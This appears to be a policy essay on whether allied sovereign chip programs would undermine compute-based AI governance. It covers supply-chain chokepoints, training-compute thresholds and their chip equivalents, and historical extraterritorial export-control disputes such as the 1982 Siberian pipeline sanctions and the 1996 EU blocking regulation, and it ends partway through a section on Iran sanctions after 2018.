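# Would Allied Sovereign Chip Programs Undermine Compute-Based AI Governance?

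## How compute-based AI governance works and why it needs allies

In compute-based governance, governments monitor, limit or steer the development of artificial intelligence through the chips and computing power it requires. Specialists measure computing power, or "compute," in arithmetic operations or chips. Policies range from American export licenses for Nvidia's data-center processors to the European Union's legal duties for developers of very large models. This approach is possible because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips, and a few companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea make those chips and the machines used to produce them.

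No single country controls the whole chip supply chain. The United States has the most influence over it, and much of that influence comes from American laws that apply to companies in allied countries. European governments in particular now want chips and data centers that they can keep using without U.S. permission. Whether such programs would weaken compute-based governance depends on its goals and on which parts of the supply chain a new supplier would replace.

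### Why chips give governments a handle on AI

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) is the founding statement of compute-based AI governance. The paper, by nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, starts with the inputs to an AI model, which are data, algorithms, compute, and people to combine them. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone publishes them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The American government tried to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s and failed. Chips are physical objects, and while one developer is using a chip, nobody else can.

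Compute has four properties that make it useful for governance. It is detectable, because large training runs need conspicuous buildings and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI accelerator (a chip built for AI calculations) of 2023 and 2024, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can disconnect a user. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and each model of chip has a published speed. Finally, its supply chain runs through chokepoints, steps that only one or a few suppliers can perform.

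Sastry and colleagues argued that these properties could let governments see who is developing what, direct computing capacity toward some uses and away from others, and enforce rules. They also acknowledged limits. A state could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site. Even a government that finds the data center can't tell which computations run there unless the owner keeps records and hands them over, which compromises privacy and commercial secrecy. Small specialized models might also be dangerous without using much compute.

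They also listed "decoupling" as a risk, because controls give the targeted states a reason to build their own supply chains. The example at the time was China, but allies can have the same incentive if they come to see dependence on American permission as a danger.

### The supply chain and its chokepoints

An AI accelerator passes through many companies before it reaches a data center, and most of them are in different countries from their customers. The shares in the table come mainly from the economist Akimitsu (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), who measured how concentrated each step was as of July 2026.

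| Step | Main companies | Home country | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom; Google and Amazon for their own chips | United States | One firm, 86% |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States; Siemens is German | Three firms, 74% |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | One firm, 100% |
| Chipmaking tools as a whole | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron; ASML | United States; Japan; Netherlands | Five firms, 70% |
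| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States | Three firms, 100% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | 90% |

Chip design comes first. Nvidia and AMD sell accelerators to outside customers, while Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that Broadcom co-designs such in-house chips with large operators. In-house chips are a serious alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly in its own chips. But all these designers are American, so a buyer who switches among them stays within US jurisdiction.

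Chip designers use electronic design automation (EDA), software that lays out and tests circuits of billions of transistors. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA as the main commercial suppliers. Siemens is German, but it built its EDA unit from an American company, Mentor Graphics.

The finished design goes to a factory, where lithography machines use light to print the pattern onto silicon wafers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and only ASML makes them. ASML and its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, sell the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. A factory without EUV can repeat the DUV printing steps to get finer patterns, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. ASML depends on Cymer, a San Diego company it bought in 2013, for the light source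 in its EUV machines, and on Zeiss in Germany for the optics.

Besides the machines that print circuits, chipmakers use Applied Materials' machines to deposit thin layers of material, Lam Research's to etch them away, and KLA's to look for defects. Tokyo Electron dominates the equipment that coats wafers with light-sensitive chemicals. TSMC runs all these machines at a scale and quality that Samsung and Intel have struggled to match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabrication plants that matter for AI chips below twenty, few enough for inspectors to watch.

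Memory and packaging deserve more attention now than they got in 2024. An accelerator needs stacks of very fast, high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, and TSMC joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), memory accounts for about two-thirds of the component costs of the leading American accelerators at the end of 2025, and the memory shortage looks set to last through 2027. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90 percent of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of leading-edge wafers. A state that built only a leading-edge factory would still have to wait in line for Korean memory and Taiwanese packaging.

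Akimitsu measures how concentrated each step of the supply chain is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud services score 1,410, design software 2,030, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography 10,000. Power therefore tends to lie far up the chain, where the final customer has no say. Akimitsu adds that a higher price for one of these inputs barely changes the cost of the finished product, so the main threat is losing the input altogether. Rivals hold chokepoints too. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

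### Denying chips and overseeing training

Governments use compute governance for two purposes that public debate often conflates. Export denial keeps chips and chipmaking tools from rival states. Training oversight sets rules for large training runs and checks compliance, whoever conducts the runs.

Export denial rests on trade law. In the United States, the Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it to restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. The Netherlands and Japan license the exports of their own toolmakers. Such controls can cut off trade abruptly. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American controls effectively closed that market. The policy worked only because Samsung, a Korean company, complied.

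Training oversight rests on laws about AI developers, mainly the EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of several American states. These laws set a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a model's developer has legal duties. They use compute to determine which models and developers are covered, and the duties apply regardless of who made the chips.

Because of that difference, the two purposes need different things from other countries. Export denial breaks down when one capable supplier decides to sell, but regulators of training can tolerate many chip suppliers, as long as a government with authority over each large run knows about it and is willing to act. Chokepoints could also help regulate training, for instance through a registry of advanced chips, which Sastry and colleagues discussed. No law now in force makes export denial and training regulation depend on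 each other.

### The thresholds now in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), updated in October 2026, these rules have applied since 2 August 2025 and became enforceable a year later. The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to postpone its separate rules for high-risk systems, but kept the 10^25 threshold.

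The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Soon after these powers took effect, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

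The American position is more fragmented. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and to share the results of safety tests. It also covered large computing clusters and foreign customers of American cloud companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of threshold regimes, lists no federal successor.

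California kept the threshold of 10^26 operations in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), the law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release. The state may add such standards. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory outside verification and "kill switches", and on 18 November his office announced next steps toward mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares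 with California's. All three states face a federal Justice Department task force that litigates against state AI laws.

### How many chips a threshold amounts to

A threshold counted in operations says little to anyone looking for a data center. The conversion into chips is simple:

Chips needed = operations ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × seconds)

A chip that performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second completes roughly 3.1×10^21 operations in a 90-day run (about 7.8 million seconds). A run of 10^25 operations therefore needs about 3,200 such chips, and a run of 10^26 needs about 32,000.

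The figure of 4×10^14 operations per second is based on an H100, which can in theory perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Chips reach only part of that speed in training because they wait for data and for each other, and 40 percent is a reasonable estimate. The calculation also assumes that all the chips work on one job for the whole period, with no failures or side experiments. A developer willing to wait 180 days needs half as many chips.

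A training run needs fewer chips if they are newer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates Google's seventh-generation in-house chip at about 2.3 times an H100 on 8-bit numbers. With the same 40 percent allowance, the 10^26 run needs about 14,000 of them and the 10^25 run about 1,400. Training at lower precision also reduces the count, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and California's law counts operations regardless of precision. A developer who trains in 8-bit therefore crosses the threshold with about half as many chips.

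The 32,000 chips are about 0.2 percent of worldwide AI computing capacity, which passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An ally with 1 percent of the total, or 150,000 H100-equivalents, could do four such training runs at once. At the power draw that Sastry and colleagues used, the servers for a 10^26 run would take about 41 megawatts, which is hard to hide, but those for a 10^25 run would take about 4 megawatts, which a regulator could easily miss among ordinary data centers.

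The largest training runs have kept growing. Sastry and colleagues estimate that training compute doubles about every six months, which is a tenfold increase in about twenty months. In February 2024 they knew of no public model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A fixed threshold therefore catches more developers each year, and the installation needed to reach it gets smaller. Legislators will have to revisit the threshold if they want to single out frontier training runs, those at or near the largest scale of their time.

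### Compute after the initial training run

The 2024 argument relied on a stable relationship in which more training compute produced more capability. Developers now also use large amounts of compute after the initial training run, and the thresholds treat the two main uses differently. Under both the AI Act and SB 53, compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through further practice and feedback, counts toward the total, but compute for inference, which a finished model uses to answer, does not.

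Sastry and colleagues knew that inference took most of the chips. Google had estimated that 60 percent of its machine-learning energy went to inference from 2019 through 2021. Inference now makes models more capable as well as letting them serve more users, because a model that reasons at length, or tries many answers and picks the best, can do things it could not do in one pass. Ansari suggests that a capability might need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but 10^24 in one that uses a lot of inference. By the formula above, training the second model would take about 320 H100s. Ansari's numbers are illustrative, not experimental results, but they show how far below the threshold a developer could drop.

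Researchers disagree about how much this damages thresholds. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher whose critique Ansari discusses, considers them shortsighted because the link between compute and risk keeps shifting. Others defend them as an easy first filter, to be followed by evaluations of the model, and Ansari ends up close to that view. This position seems sounder, because serving a powerful model to millions of people still takes large data centers, so that compute remains visible even when the training run was modest.

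Ansari also rated twenty ways of monitoring or limiting inference, such as checks by cloud companies on their customers. Fifteen already have working technology, but none works against a capable state that runs the data center itself and does not want to be checked. Oversight across borders therefore depends more on the host government's willingness to cooperate than on the technology.

### Sovereign compute and the reach of American law

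Sovereign compute is computing capacity that a state can keep using without another state's permission. Politicians use the phrase for quite different things. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, distinguish three senses: where the data center is, the nationality of the company that owns it, and the nationality of the company that supplies its accelerators. Chip designers rarely own factories, so where the chips are made and who owns the factory is a fourth sense.

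Under the territorial principle, a host state has ordinary police power over a data center's building, staff and electricity. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) studied this power as a source of influence for the minority of countries that host advanced chips. Under the nationality principle, a state may also regulate its own companies abroad, so one state can host a data center while another regulates its operator. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those accounted for 48 percent of the total investment, and for 56 percent of investment in projects with a stated AI use. The estimate is rough because the data end in 2024, investment is only a proxy for computing capacity, and the operator could not be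 identified for projects worth 36 percent of the total. Even so, a large part of what governments outside the United States count as domestic capacity is subject to American law through its operator.

Who designs and makes the chips matters on a longer timescale. If a supplier's government turns hostile, installed chips will normally keep working unless they contain a hardware-enabled mechanism, a built-in function that lets someone else check or limit their location or use. But the supply of replacements stops. Accelerators fall behind newer ones within a few years, so a country with its own buildings and operators but foreign chips has a kind of sovereignty that declines unless it can replace them.

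Chips made in a country's own factory can still fall under American export controls through the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers a good made abroad if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. It applies only to the destinations, customers and types of goods that the Commerce Department lists. The good need not contain any American parts, whereas the older "de minimis" test is based on the share of American content in a product.

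Suppose a European company on European soil makes accelerators of its own design, using software from Synopsys and etching machines from Lam Research. If the rule covers those chips and a buyer in China, the company needs an American license for the sale. If it sells without one, it risks fines, prosecution and the loss of American tools, spare parts and software, and that loss would eventually stop the factory. Every leading-edge plant uses American equipment, so they all face this risk. The rule can be used to deny exports, but it gives American officials no right to inspect a training run in Europe.

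The United States bases its claim to this power on the technology involved, even though the sale takes place abroad and the seller is foreign. Lawyers call such measures extraterritorial controls, meaning national rules applied to what foreign companies do outside that nation's territory. America's allies have been contesting them since long before anyone trained a large AI model.

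## The Siberian gas pipeline dispute, 1981–1982

The sharpest early dispute over extraterritorial export controls was about the Siberian gas pipeline. In June 1982 President Reagan forbade companies in Western Europe to sell the Soviet Union pipeline equipment made with American technology. The companies' own governments urged or ordered them to deliver the equipment, and by October French, British, Italian and West German companies had all defied the ban. Reagan lifted it in November.

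### Gas, loans and compressors

The Soviet Union wanted to bring gas from the Urengoy field in western Siberia to Western Europe through a new pipeline about 3,000 miles long, but it lacked the money and some of the equipment. European companies would supply pipe and compressors, European banks would finance the purchases, and European utilities would buy the gas for 25 years. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold 1982), a brief for the US Congress, put the extra exports at 40 billion cubic meters a year. West Germany had signed for 10.5 billion of that and France for 8 billion.

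*The Reagan Pipeline Sanctions* (Dziggel, 2016) describes separate contracts for the loans, the equipment and the gas, although newspapers called the deal a swap of gas for pipes. Mannesmann of West Germany and Creusot-Loire of France were to supply 22 compressor stations for $940 million, and Nuovo Pignone of Italy another 19 for $560 million. The Soviet negotiators insisted on a low interest rate, so the German banks charged a nominal 7.8 percent and the manufacturers raised their prices to make up part of the difference. Hardt and Gold estimated the true rate at about 9.6 percent, still below the market rate.

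European governments liked the deal because it reduced their dependence on Middle Eastern oil and gave work to steel and machinery companies in a recession. Reagan's officials worried that the Soviet Union could later threaten to cut off the gas, and that it could spend the hard currency it earned on Western technology. According to *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew, 2019), Soviet gas would make up about 30 percent of the gas used in West Germany, France, Italy and Spain, which supported the American concern, but only 5 to 6 percent of Western Europe's total energy, which supported the European position.

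### Martial law and the first sanctions

On 13 December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law and began arresting leaders of Solidarity, an independent trade union with some nine million members. NATO had a plan for sanctions if Soviet troops invaded Poland but none for a crackdown by the Polish government, and the allies disagreed about how responsible the Soviet leadership was.

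Reagan blamed Moscow and, on 29 December, with about five hours' notice to the Europeans, suspended licenses for high-technology exports to the Soviet Union. He also extended the existing controls on oil and gas equipment to the machinery that moves gas through pipelines. The measures applied to American companies, and his officials argued for months about whether to apply them abroad. The Defense Department wanted to stop the pipeline. The State Department opposed covering foreign subsidiaries and licensees, partly because American diplomats were still asking the allies to adopt similar measures, according to *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (1982), a paper for the National Security Council released by the CIA.

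In March the European Community cut imports of about sixty Soviet products, worth some $150 million a year, and by May the industrial countries had agreed to raise the interest rate on official loans to the Soviet Union. The State Department had used the threat of wider pipeline sanctions to win these concessions, and had also promised to help France support the franc. Reagan did not honor the promise. President Mitterrand then announced that France would do no more, and on 18 June Reagan extended the sanctions.

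### Why a rotor mattered

Gas loses pressure as it travels, so a long pipeline needs a compressor station about every hundred kilometers. At each station, a turbine burns some of the gas to drive the compressor. The turbine's rotor is a spinning shaft with blades that must withstand great heat and speed. Three European companies, AEG-Kanis of West Germany, John Brown Engineering of Scotland and Nuovo Pignone, had orders for a total of 125 turbines. They built the turbines with General Electric technology and bought finished rotors from General Electric.

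Those rotors were worth $175 million, according to a newspaper report reprinted in *Soviet Pipeline*, a 1982 information pack from the Congressional Research Service. The contracts for the 41 compressor stations came to $1.5 billion. American parts worth about 12 percent of that could therefore delay the rest.

Soviet factories could make only poor turbines. The Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982), which supported the sanctions, said Soviet turbines needed an overhaul every 800 hours, compared with every 20,000 hours for General Electric's. In Western Europe, only Alsthom-Atlantique of France was equipped to make the rotors, and it worked under a General Electric license. The June measures were meant to cut off that supply.

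Even without the ban, Alsthom was a poor substitute. American diplomats in Bonn reported in August 1982 that AEG's managers thought Alsthom's rotors were too expensive and doubted that the company wanted to start large-scale production. AEG's agreement with General Electric also covered its other turbines, so a dispute over the pipeline put much more of its business at risk. Europe had a factory that could make the critical part, but General Electric owned the design, and the customers depended on General Electric for other things. American parts in Dutch chipmaking machines would later give US officials similar leverage.

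### What the June rules claimed

The United States had controlled some oil and gas exports to the Soviet Union since 1978. The table is based on a chart that government lawyers drew up in August 1982, which is now in *Sanctions*, a file of declassified White House papers at the Reagan Library.

| In force from | American equipment and technology | Equipment from American-owned companies abroad | Foreign equipment made with American technology |
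|---|---|---|---|
| August 1978 | Exploration and production | Not covered | Covered if the technology left the United States after this date |
| 30 December 1981 | Transmission and refining added | Not covered | Same test for transmission and refining technology, from this date |
| 22 June 1982 | No change | All oil and gas equipment | Covered whenever the technology left, if a license agreement was still running or the maker had agreed to follow US export rules |

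The last column shows an early form of the foreign direct product rule, whose June version was retroactive. Senior lawyers at the State, Defense, Commerce and Treasury departments and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel thought that a government able to forbid an export could attach conditions to it, and that American law clearly allowed controls on subsidiaries. But General Electric had sent its rotor technology to Alsthom before any such condition existed, and the lawyers saw "a significant risk" that an American court would reject the rule for that reason. They also found no support in international law for a claim based only on a technology's American origin.

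Alsthom's license required it to comply with American export regulations, but State and Commerce lawyers had pointed out in an earlier paper that this clause did not make an invalid regulation valid. Another clause barred shipments to the Soviet Union only of items that the Western allies had jointly agreed to control, and turbines were not among them.

The lawyers therefore recommended penalties that the Commerce Department could impose without going to court first. One such penalty, a denial order, forbids anyone, in any country, to supply a named company with American goods or technology. It works even if the company has broken no law of its own country, because the company usually needs American supplies more than the forbidden sale.

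### How the allies answered

West Germany's government replied that "the pipeline will be built." France's foreign minister spoke of a "progressive divorce" between Europe and the United States. Nephew notes that the companies at first began to comply. They changed their position because their governments gave them orders, or at least political cover.

Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act, which Parliament had passed in 1980 largely in response to American antitrust cases against British companies. It is a blocking law, one that forbids domestic companies to obey another state's extraterritorial controls. On 30 June 1982 the trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, made an order naming the American re-export rules as a threat to British trade. On 2 August he forbade four companies, including John Brown, to comply with the rules, as he told the House of Lords (Hansard, 1982). The penalty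 for disobeying was an unlimited fine. Ministers gave similar directions to three more companies in September and November (Hansard, 1993).

The direction meant John Brown could no longer use the American ban as an excuse for not delivering its turbines, though it did not order the company to deliver them. It also gave the company an argument in American courts, where a foreign company may plead that its own government compelled it to act. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher made this point in a letter of 10 September (10 Downing Street, 1982).

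Jobs mattered a great deal to Thatcher. A trade minister told the Commons that British companies had won pipeline contracts worth more than £200 million (Hansard, 1982), and the MP who questioned him put John Brown's share at over £100 million. Lord Ponsonby, speaking for the Labour opposition in the Lords, said about 3,000 British jobs depended on the contracts. John Brown had warned that it might dismiss some or all of its 1,700 staff by the end of the year, in a town where unemployment was close to 20 percent. Thatcher said in a *TV Interview for BBC* that Britain felt "deeply wounded by a friend." Reagan's national security adviser, William Clark, had told him in a brief filed under *Cold War* that John Brown's parent company could afford to lose the whole subsidiary.

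In France the test case was Dresser-France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Dallas that had an order for 21 compressors. In late August the French government ordered it to ship them, and threatened to requisition its factory and fill the order itself if it refused. Dresser-France shipped, breaking American law to obey French law. In September a court in The Hague faced a similar conflict and ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Houston company, to deliver equipment it had withheld because of the embargo.

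West Germany and Italy were more hesitant. AEG-Kanis had a $265 million contract and a parent company close to bankruptcy, but its managers waited for talks with the economics minister before deciding. In August the American lawyers still knew of no binding order from Bonn, Rome or Paris like the British one. Italy's foreign minister announced on 24 July that the government would honor the signed contracts. The leader of the Social Democrats, a small coalition party, threatened to bring down the government over this, and the American embassy described Italy as isolated in Europe, but Nuovo Pignone still shipped.

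Lisa Martin, a political scientist whose *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) is the basis of much of Nephew's account, calls this sequence "negative bandwagoning" because each government found it easier to defy the sanctions once another had done so. She argues more broadly that allies join sanctions when the leading state makes a credible commitment, above all by accepting costs of its own, and when an international institution is involved. In 1982 both conditions were missing. Reagan had ended his predecessor's embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union, and on 30 July he authorized talks on extending the grain agreement and selling more (Reagan Library 1982). Japan also had a grievance from 1981, when its prime minister agreed to Reagan's request that the manufacturer Komatsu give up a Soviet order for pipelaying machines. Ten days later the Commerce Department licensed Komatsu's American rival,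 Caterpillar, to make the same export.

### Penalties and retreat

The Commerce Department answered the French shipments by cutting off Dresser-France and Creusot-Loire from all American goods, services and technology. Within about a week the administration narrowed the ban to oil and gas equipment, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. softens ban* reported. The change made a difference to the other companies but not to Dresser-France, which bought nothing else from the United States. George Shultz, the new secretary of state, recommended the same limited order for John Brown and told Reagan that the company's wider American business left room for a heavier penalty later. The Commerce Department blacklisted Nuovo Pignone on 4 September, and then AEG-Kanis. In October customs officers in the United States seized $3 million of turbine parts bound for Nuovo Pignone, which said they were for Algeria.

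The penalties also hurt the American companies that sold to these firms. In September, members of Congress tried and failed to cancel the sanctions, but the attempt showed European governments that resistance was working. Studies by the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that suppliers elsewhere could fill most of the gap and that the Soviet Union would find ways to pay for the technology it needed.

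On 13 November Reagan lifted both the December and the June measures, although Poland was still under martial law. He presented the decision as part of an agreement under which the allies would tighten controls on strategic goods, coordinate their lending to the Soviet Union, and sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives. Thatcher welcomed the agreement and the planned studies (Hansard, 1982). But the British and French foreign ministers insisted that the United States had lifted the sanctions unilaterally, not in exchange for anything.

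### Three readings of the outcome

The sanctions failed by the aims that Reagan's officials stated or implied. They did not end martial law, and the Soviet Union finished the pipeline. European companies signed new Soviet contracts worth $1.5 billion in the six months after the dispute. Some later became wary of American suppliers who might be forced to cut them off. *Undermining “The Deal of the Century”* (Von Kannewurff, 2019) uses declassified American records to argue that Reagan gradually gave up unilateral pressure once he saw how little it achieved. That account contradicts the claim that the sanctions helped to win the Cold War.

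Twenty years earlier, in 1962, the Kennedy administration had persuaded West Germany to cancel sales of wide steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline, but Britain and Italy kept selling. Soviet mills, which had made no 40-inch pipe in 1961, made 600,000 tons in 1965, though of somewhat lower quality. George Ball, a senior State Department official at the time, recalled that the Soviet ambassador later thanked him for forcing the Soviet Union to build the mills.

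A more favorable reading rests on what the allies did together afterwards. Charles Ries, who worked on energy at the State Department, says in an oral history edited by Masoud that the quarrel made European governments examine a gas policy they had left to the gas companies. In 1983 the members of the International Energy Agency, a body of Western oil- and gas-importing countries, agreed on limits to dependence on insecure suppliers. European companies then paid extra to develop Norwegian gas, including the large Troll field. These were real gains, and the dispute put the subject on the agenda, but it is harder to credit the June ban with them. The allies had already raised Soviet interest rates and cut some imports before the ban, when wider sanctions were only a threat, and they agreed on the rest only as the ban ended or afterwards.

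The Reagan administration was right that dependence on Soviet gas would give Moscow leverage over Western Europe, although this became clear only forty years later, under a different government. The Heritage Foundation's *Resisting Pipeline Pressures* argued in July 1982 that Reagan should never have tied his case to Poland, because the real danger was dependence. The Soviet Union kept supplying Western Europe for the rest of the Cold War. Russia then cut the flow through Ukraine during disputes in 2006 and 2009, and in 2022, after invading Ukraine, it cut most of its pipeline deliveries to the European Union. Although the warning was sound, the allies rejected the way the United States acted on it, and being right about the danger would not have made the turbine ban easier to enforce.

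Antony Blinken, later the American secretary of state, wrote a book about the dispute in 1987. The website Riddle quotes him as calling it "a mistake" to treat the crisis as a footnote.

### CoCom, the negotiated alternative

Western governments had set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to decide what to withhold from the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris, and its members in 1982 were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland and the alliance's newest member, Spain. It had no founding treaty and no power to punish anyone.

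CoCom's members kept three lists, one for arms, one for nuclear items and one for industrial goods with military uses. Every member had to agree before an item was added. A government that wanted to let a company sell a listed item to a communist country had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could block it. Each government enforced the lists through its own export licenses, so a French company that lost a sale because of CoCom was obeying French law and a rule its own government had accepted. Because every member had to agree, the lists were shorter than American officials wanted. They did not include turbines for gas pipelines, and the lawyers who reviewed the June ban warned that sanctions against an ally could disrupt CoCom's work on tightening existing controls.

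CoCom's controls had several gaps. Members granted one another many exceptions, especially during the détente of the 1970s. Goods could pass through neutral countries outside CoCom, such as Austria, Sweden and Switzerland. Enforcement depended on each member's customs and licensing officials. The worst known breach began in late 1982, just as the pipeline dispute was ending, when Toshiba Machine of Japan started shipping the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. The shipments continued until 1984, with controllers from the Norwegian company Kongsberg and false export papers that hid what the machines could do. The US Congress barred both suppliers from the American market for a time, so the United States relied on its own law even where the allies had agreed on a rule.

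CoCom's members tightened its export control lists after 1982, notably for computers. Then the Soviet Union dissolved, and governments that had restricted technology sales to it began offering its successor states aid and trade. The members could not agree on which countries should replace them as targets, and they closed CoCom on 31 March 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it in 1996 and included Russia. Its members also agree on control lists by consensus, but each decides whether to approve its own exports, and the others cannot veto them.

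## Iran sanctions and Nord Stream 2, 1996–2022

In 1996 the US Congress passed two laws that penalized foreign companies for doing business with third countries. The Helms-Burton Act dealt with Cuba, and the Iran and Libya Sanctions Act dealt with investment in Iranian and Libyan oil and gas. Reagan's officials had based their 1982 claim to jurisdiction on American technology or ownership, but the new laws required neither. A European company that used no American parts, staff or money could still lose access to the American market because of a deal in Cuba or Iran. Lawyers call such penalties secondary sanctions.

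Under Helms-Burton, Americans whose property Cuba had expropriated could sue foreign companies that now used it, and the State Department could refuse entry to those companies' executives and their spouses and children. Under the Iran-Libya law, the president had to penalize any foreign company that invested more than a set amount, soon $20 million a year, in Iran's oil and gas. He could choose from penalties that included a ban on loans from American banks and limits on selling to the United States.

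### The blocking law of 1996

The European Union answered on 22 November 1996 with a blocking law, as Britain had done in 1982. The annex to *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996) lists the American laws it covers. Article 5 forbids EU companies to comply with those laws, "actively or by deliberate omission", or with foreign court orders based on them. Article 4 bars courts and authorities in the EU from recognizing foreign judgments that give effect to the listed laws. A company must tell the European Commission within 30 days if the laws harm its interests. Each member state sets its own penalties for violations.

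Article 6 lets a company that loses money because of a listed law recover its losses and legal costs from whoever caused them, and a court may seize and sell that party's assets in the EU, including shares in European companies. This remedy suits lawsuits under Helms-Burton. If an American company won damages in Florida from a Spanish hotel chain, the chain could sue in Spain and recover the money from the American company's European property. The remedy is much less useful when a president cuts a company off from American banks, because state immunity normally protects foreign governments from such suits.

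The regulation also lets the Commission authorize a company to obey the American law if refusing would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's.

### The settlement of 1998

The first big case under the Iran-Libya law came in 1997, when Total of France, Gazprom of Russia and Petronas of Malaysia agreed to develop part of Iran's South Pars gas field for about $2 billion. Clinton had to either punish a leading French company or leave his own law unenforced, a situation that the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Waives Sanctions on Iran Gas Deal* called untenable.

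He settled the matter at a summit in London on 18 May 1998. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright found that the three companies had broken the law, then waived the penalties in the national interest. According to a White House fact sheet reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Waiver of Sanctions Under Iran and Libya Sanctions Act* (1998), the EU agreed in return to give priority to the risk of weapons proliferation in Iran, stop sales of dual-use technology that might end up in weapons programs, and share more information. Albright said she expected similar decisions in future cases like South Pars as long as the cooperation lasted. On Cuba, both sides agreed to refuse government loans, subsidies and insurance to companies investing in illegally expropriated property.

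The leaders gave different accounts of what they had agreed. In *The President's News Conference With European Union Leaders in London, United Kingdom* (American Presidency Project, 1998), Commission President Jacques Santer said the deal freed European companies from the threat of sanctions, while Prime Minister Tony Blair called it "a basis for a lasting solution." Blair's account was more accurate. Clinton had promised in April 1997 to ask Congress for authority to grant broader Helms-Burton waivers, and *The EU-U.S. Compromise on the Helms-Burton and D'Amato Acts* (Smis and Van der Borght, 1999) noted that he was still promising to do so a year later. Congress never agreed, so presidents suspended the right to sue every six months until Trump let the lawsuits begin in 2019.

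The blocking law was probably one of several pressures that helped produce this settlement. The EU had also started a case against Helms-Burton at the World Trade Organization, which it suspended under the 1997 understanding. Total's refusal to back down mattered at least as much as the law. An American official said in a briefing kept by the American Presidency Project that Clinton had written to the French and Russian presidents, and that senior officials had tried to persuade at least one of the three companies to withdraw. None did. The regulation committed the EU in advance to opposing any penalty on Total, which gave Clinton a reason not to impose one. Because he never did, it is unknown whether Total would have stayed in Iran if it had lost its American banks.

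### The second test, after 2018

By the time the dispute returned, Congress had made its Iran sanctions much harder to ignore. Under laws passed from 2010 onward, a foreign bank that handled significant payments for listed Iranian institutions could lose its correspondent accounts in the United States, through which it makes dollar payments for its customers. Few banks can operate internationally without these accounts, so a European company that wanted to stay in Iran also had to find a bank willing to take that risk.

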